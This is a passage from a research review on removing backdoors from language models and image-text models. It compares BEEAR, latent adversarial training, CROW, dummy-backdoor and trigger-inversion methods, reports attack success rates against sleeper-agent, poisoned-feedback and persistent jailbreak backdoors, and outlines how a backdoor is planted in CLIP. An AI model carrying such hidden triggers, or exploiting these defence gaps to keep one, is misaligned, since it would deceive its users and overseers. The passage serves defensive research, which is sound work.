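BEEAR may suppress the backdoor without removing it, as I-BAU and SAU often did with images. It never trains the model on a triggered prompt, so it doesn't directly train the early layers to stop detecting the trigger. Zeng and colleagues don't report retraining the repaired models on poisoned examples, which would test whether the backdoor remains.

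The two experiments also differ in the backdoor and in what the defender knows. Zeng and colleagues planted their own version in Mistral-7b using the data from *Sleeper Agents*, and the trigger produced unsafe code in only about half of the tasks. They gave BEEAR 1,000 samples of unsafe code from the same dataset as examples of unwanted behaviour, though not the samples used to plant the backdoor. A real defender would have to guess that the attacker wanted unsafe code and write the examples without the attacker's data.

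Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that BEEAR may not work well if the attacker wants the model to insert particular web addresses while the defender trains against harmful answers in general. A backdoor that changes a model's opinion of a politician would raise the same problem, because "Sure" does not indicate that behaviour.

### A separate perturbation for each prompt

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) computes a different perturbation for each prompt. It perturbs four layers at once and, unlike BEEAR, limits the L2 norm at each layer. Like BEEAR, it searches for perturbations that cause a specified bad behaviour. The paper also tested a search that only pushed the model away from good answers. Compared with the targeted search, this protected the model about as well against some jailbreaks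 (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and much worse against others.

The backdoor experiments used five models whose makers had poisoned the human feedback. The repair used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable. The inner loop searched for perturbations that reversed this preference, and the outer loop trained the model to keep the right preference despite them. The table shows safety scores from a separate model for three of the triggers, with higher scores for safer answers.

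| Trigger | Before | DPO alone | DPO with latent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |

The last two columns use the same data and training objective, so the difference between them is good evidence that the search itself helps. DPO alone strengthened one of the other backdoors. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was less than one percentage point lower with the search than without it.

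The repair didn't always remove the backdoor completely. After repair, the ILoveAppleJuice model scored 0.00 with the trigger and 3.95 without it, so the trigger still made its answers less safe. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test their method on a sleeper-agent model, though they suggest it solves the sleeper-agent problem. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

They did test relapse in a different task, making models forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. Retraining on two examples restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance for ordinary unlearning methods and 59.9% for methods that included latent search. The search made relearning harder but did not prevent it. It is still unknown whether the same is true of backdoors.

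### Independent tests of BEEAR

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed independent results for BEEAR in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*. They compared BEEAR with fine-tuning on refusals and with CROW, which trains a model to keep its embeddings consistent from layer to layer under adversarial perturbations. Each entry is the ASR in per cent.

| Backdoor | Model | Before | Refusals | BEEAR | CROW |
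|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | 95.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 7.2 |
| Long trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 75.5 |
| JailbreakLoRA-loss | Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6 | 0.5 | 89.9 | 4.8 |
| The team's own attack | Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| Sleeper agent | Mistral-7B | 93.2 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 59.5 |
| Poisoned feedback | Llama-2-7b | 26.9 | 28.8 | 38.9 | 28.4 |

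BEEAR was no better than simple fine-tuning on refusals against the ordinary backdoor. Its advantage is clearest against the sleeper agent, which fine-tuning barely affected. A pruning method that removes unimportant weights also reduced the sleeper agent's ASR to zero, so BEEAR isn't the only method that works against it.

BEEAR may have failed on JailbreakLoRA-loss because of the "safe" answers it trains on. In most of the original tests, these are the model's own answers to untriggered prompts, but the JailbreakLoRA-loss model complied with 98.1% of harmful requests even without the trigger. If Zhang and colleagues kept this setting, the outer loop trained the model on harmful answers. This can't be the full explanation, because BEEAR reduced the ASR of a related attack from 42.3% to 0.5% even though that model complied with 53.4% of untriggered harmful requests. A defender can avoid the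 risk by supplying refusals written by people or taken from a trusted model.

The poisoned-feedback result also conflicts with the original tests, where BEEAR reduced a similar attack's success rate from 99.16% to 0.83%. In the newer test, the trigger worked on only 26.9% of requests before the repair, which suggests that the model or the measurement method differed. The rise to 38.9% is therefore weak evidence that BEEAR strengthens such backdoors.

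BEEAR fails most clearly against the attack that Zhang and colleagues designed to survive later defences. After BEEAR was applied, the attack success rate was still 97.6% on Llama-3.1-8B, 88.9% on Mistral-7B and 76.4% on Llama-2-7b. The team had an interest in showing that their own attack survives and older ones don't, so other researchers should repeat both results. But even one reproducible attack that survives BEEAR would show that it can't certify a model as free of backdoors.

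*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* also reran BEEAR, on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The review found stable results on Qwen models, mixed results on Llama models and little effect against the EmbedX attack. The results of fine-tuning on refusals also depended on the model. Against a long trigger, it reduced the ASR from 56% to 6% on one Qwen model, but on a Llama model the ASR rose from 82% to 88%.

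### Other ways to find or replace the trigger

Several newer defences for language models avoid the min-max search. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses known backdoors to remove unknown ones. Averaged over word, sentence and paragraph triggers, the attack success rate after repair was 2.92% for Llama-3-8B, 4.42% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 5.88% for Mistral-7B. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) plants a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, then removes it to weaken the attacker's backdoor as well.

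Both methods rely on the assumption that different backdoors share some internal mechanisms, much as BEEAR relies on triggers having similar effects on the embeddings. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) tests this assumption on models with eight backdoors, such as ones that switch the output to French or put it in capitals. The experiment removes one backdoor at a time and measures how the other seven change.

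*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) changes the weights directly, but it assumes that the defender already knows the trigger. That is an easier task than the one BEEAR was designed for, in which the trigger is unknown. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) first finds the trigger and then removes the backdoor, in models that generate text by filling in blanks instead of always writing from left to right. To remove it, the method trains the model on its own behaviour on 512 clean prompts. This reduced the mean ASR from 0.95 to 0.01 with almost no change in answer quality. For these models at least, the discreteness of text did not prevent the defender from finding a usable trigger.

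### Image-text models

Models that combine images and text are closer to the original setting, because the image is still continuous. CLIP, a widely used example, has one network for images and another for captions. *Efficient Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2024) describes how training brings matching images and captions together in a shared space. For image Iᵢ and its caption Tᵢ, half of the loss is

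−ln [exp(S(Iᵢ, Tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(S(Iᵢ, Tⱼ)/τ)]

S measures similarity, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The formula is the cross-entropy loss with captions in place of classes. The other half of the loss compares each caption with all the images in the same way. An attacker can plant a backdoor by pairing triggered images with captions of the target, and the model will then match any triggered image to the target's caption.

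Zhu and colleagues extended BI-BAU, their min-max method for image classifiers, to models trained on images and captions. They use the contrastive loss and update only the image network, so the search for a trigger can still follow gradients through the pixels and doesn't need to cover the text. This extension is more direct than BEEAR's, but it doesn't address triggers that an attacker hides in the captions.
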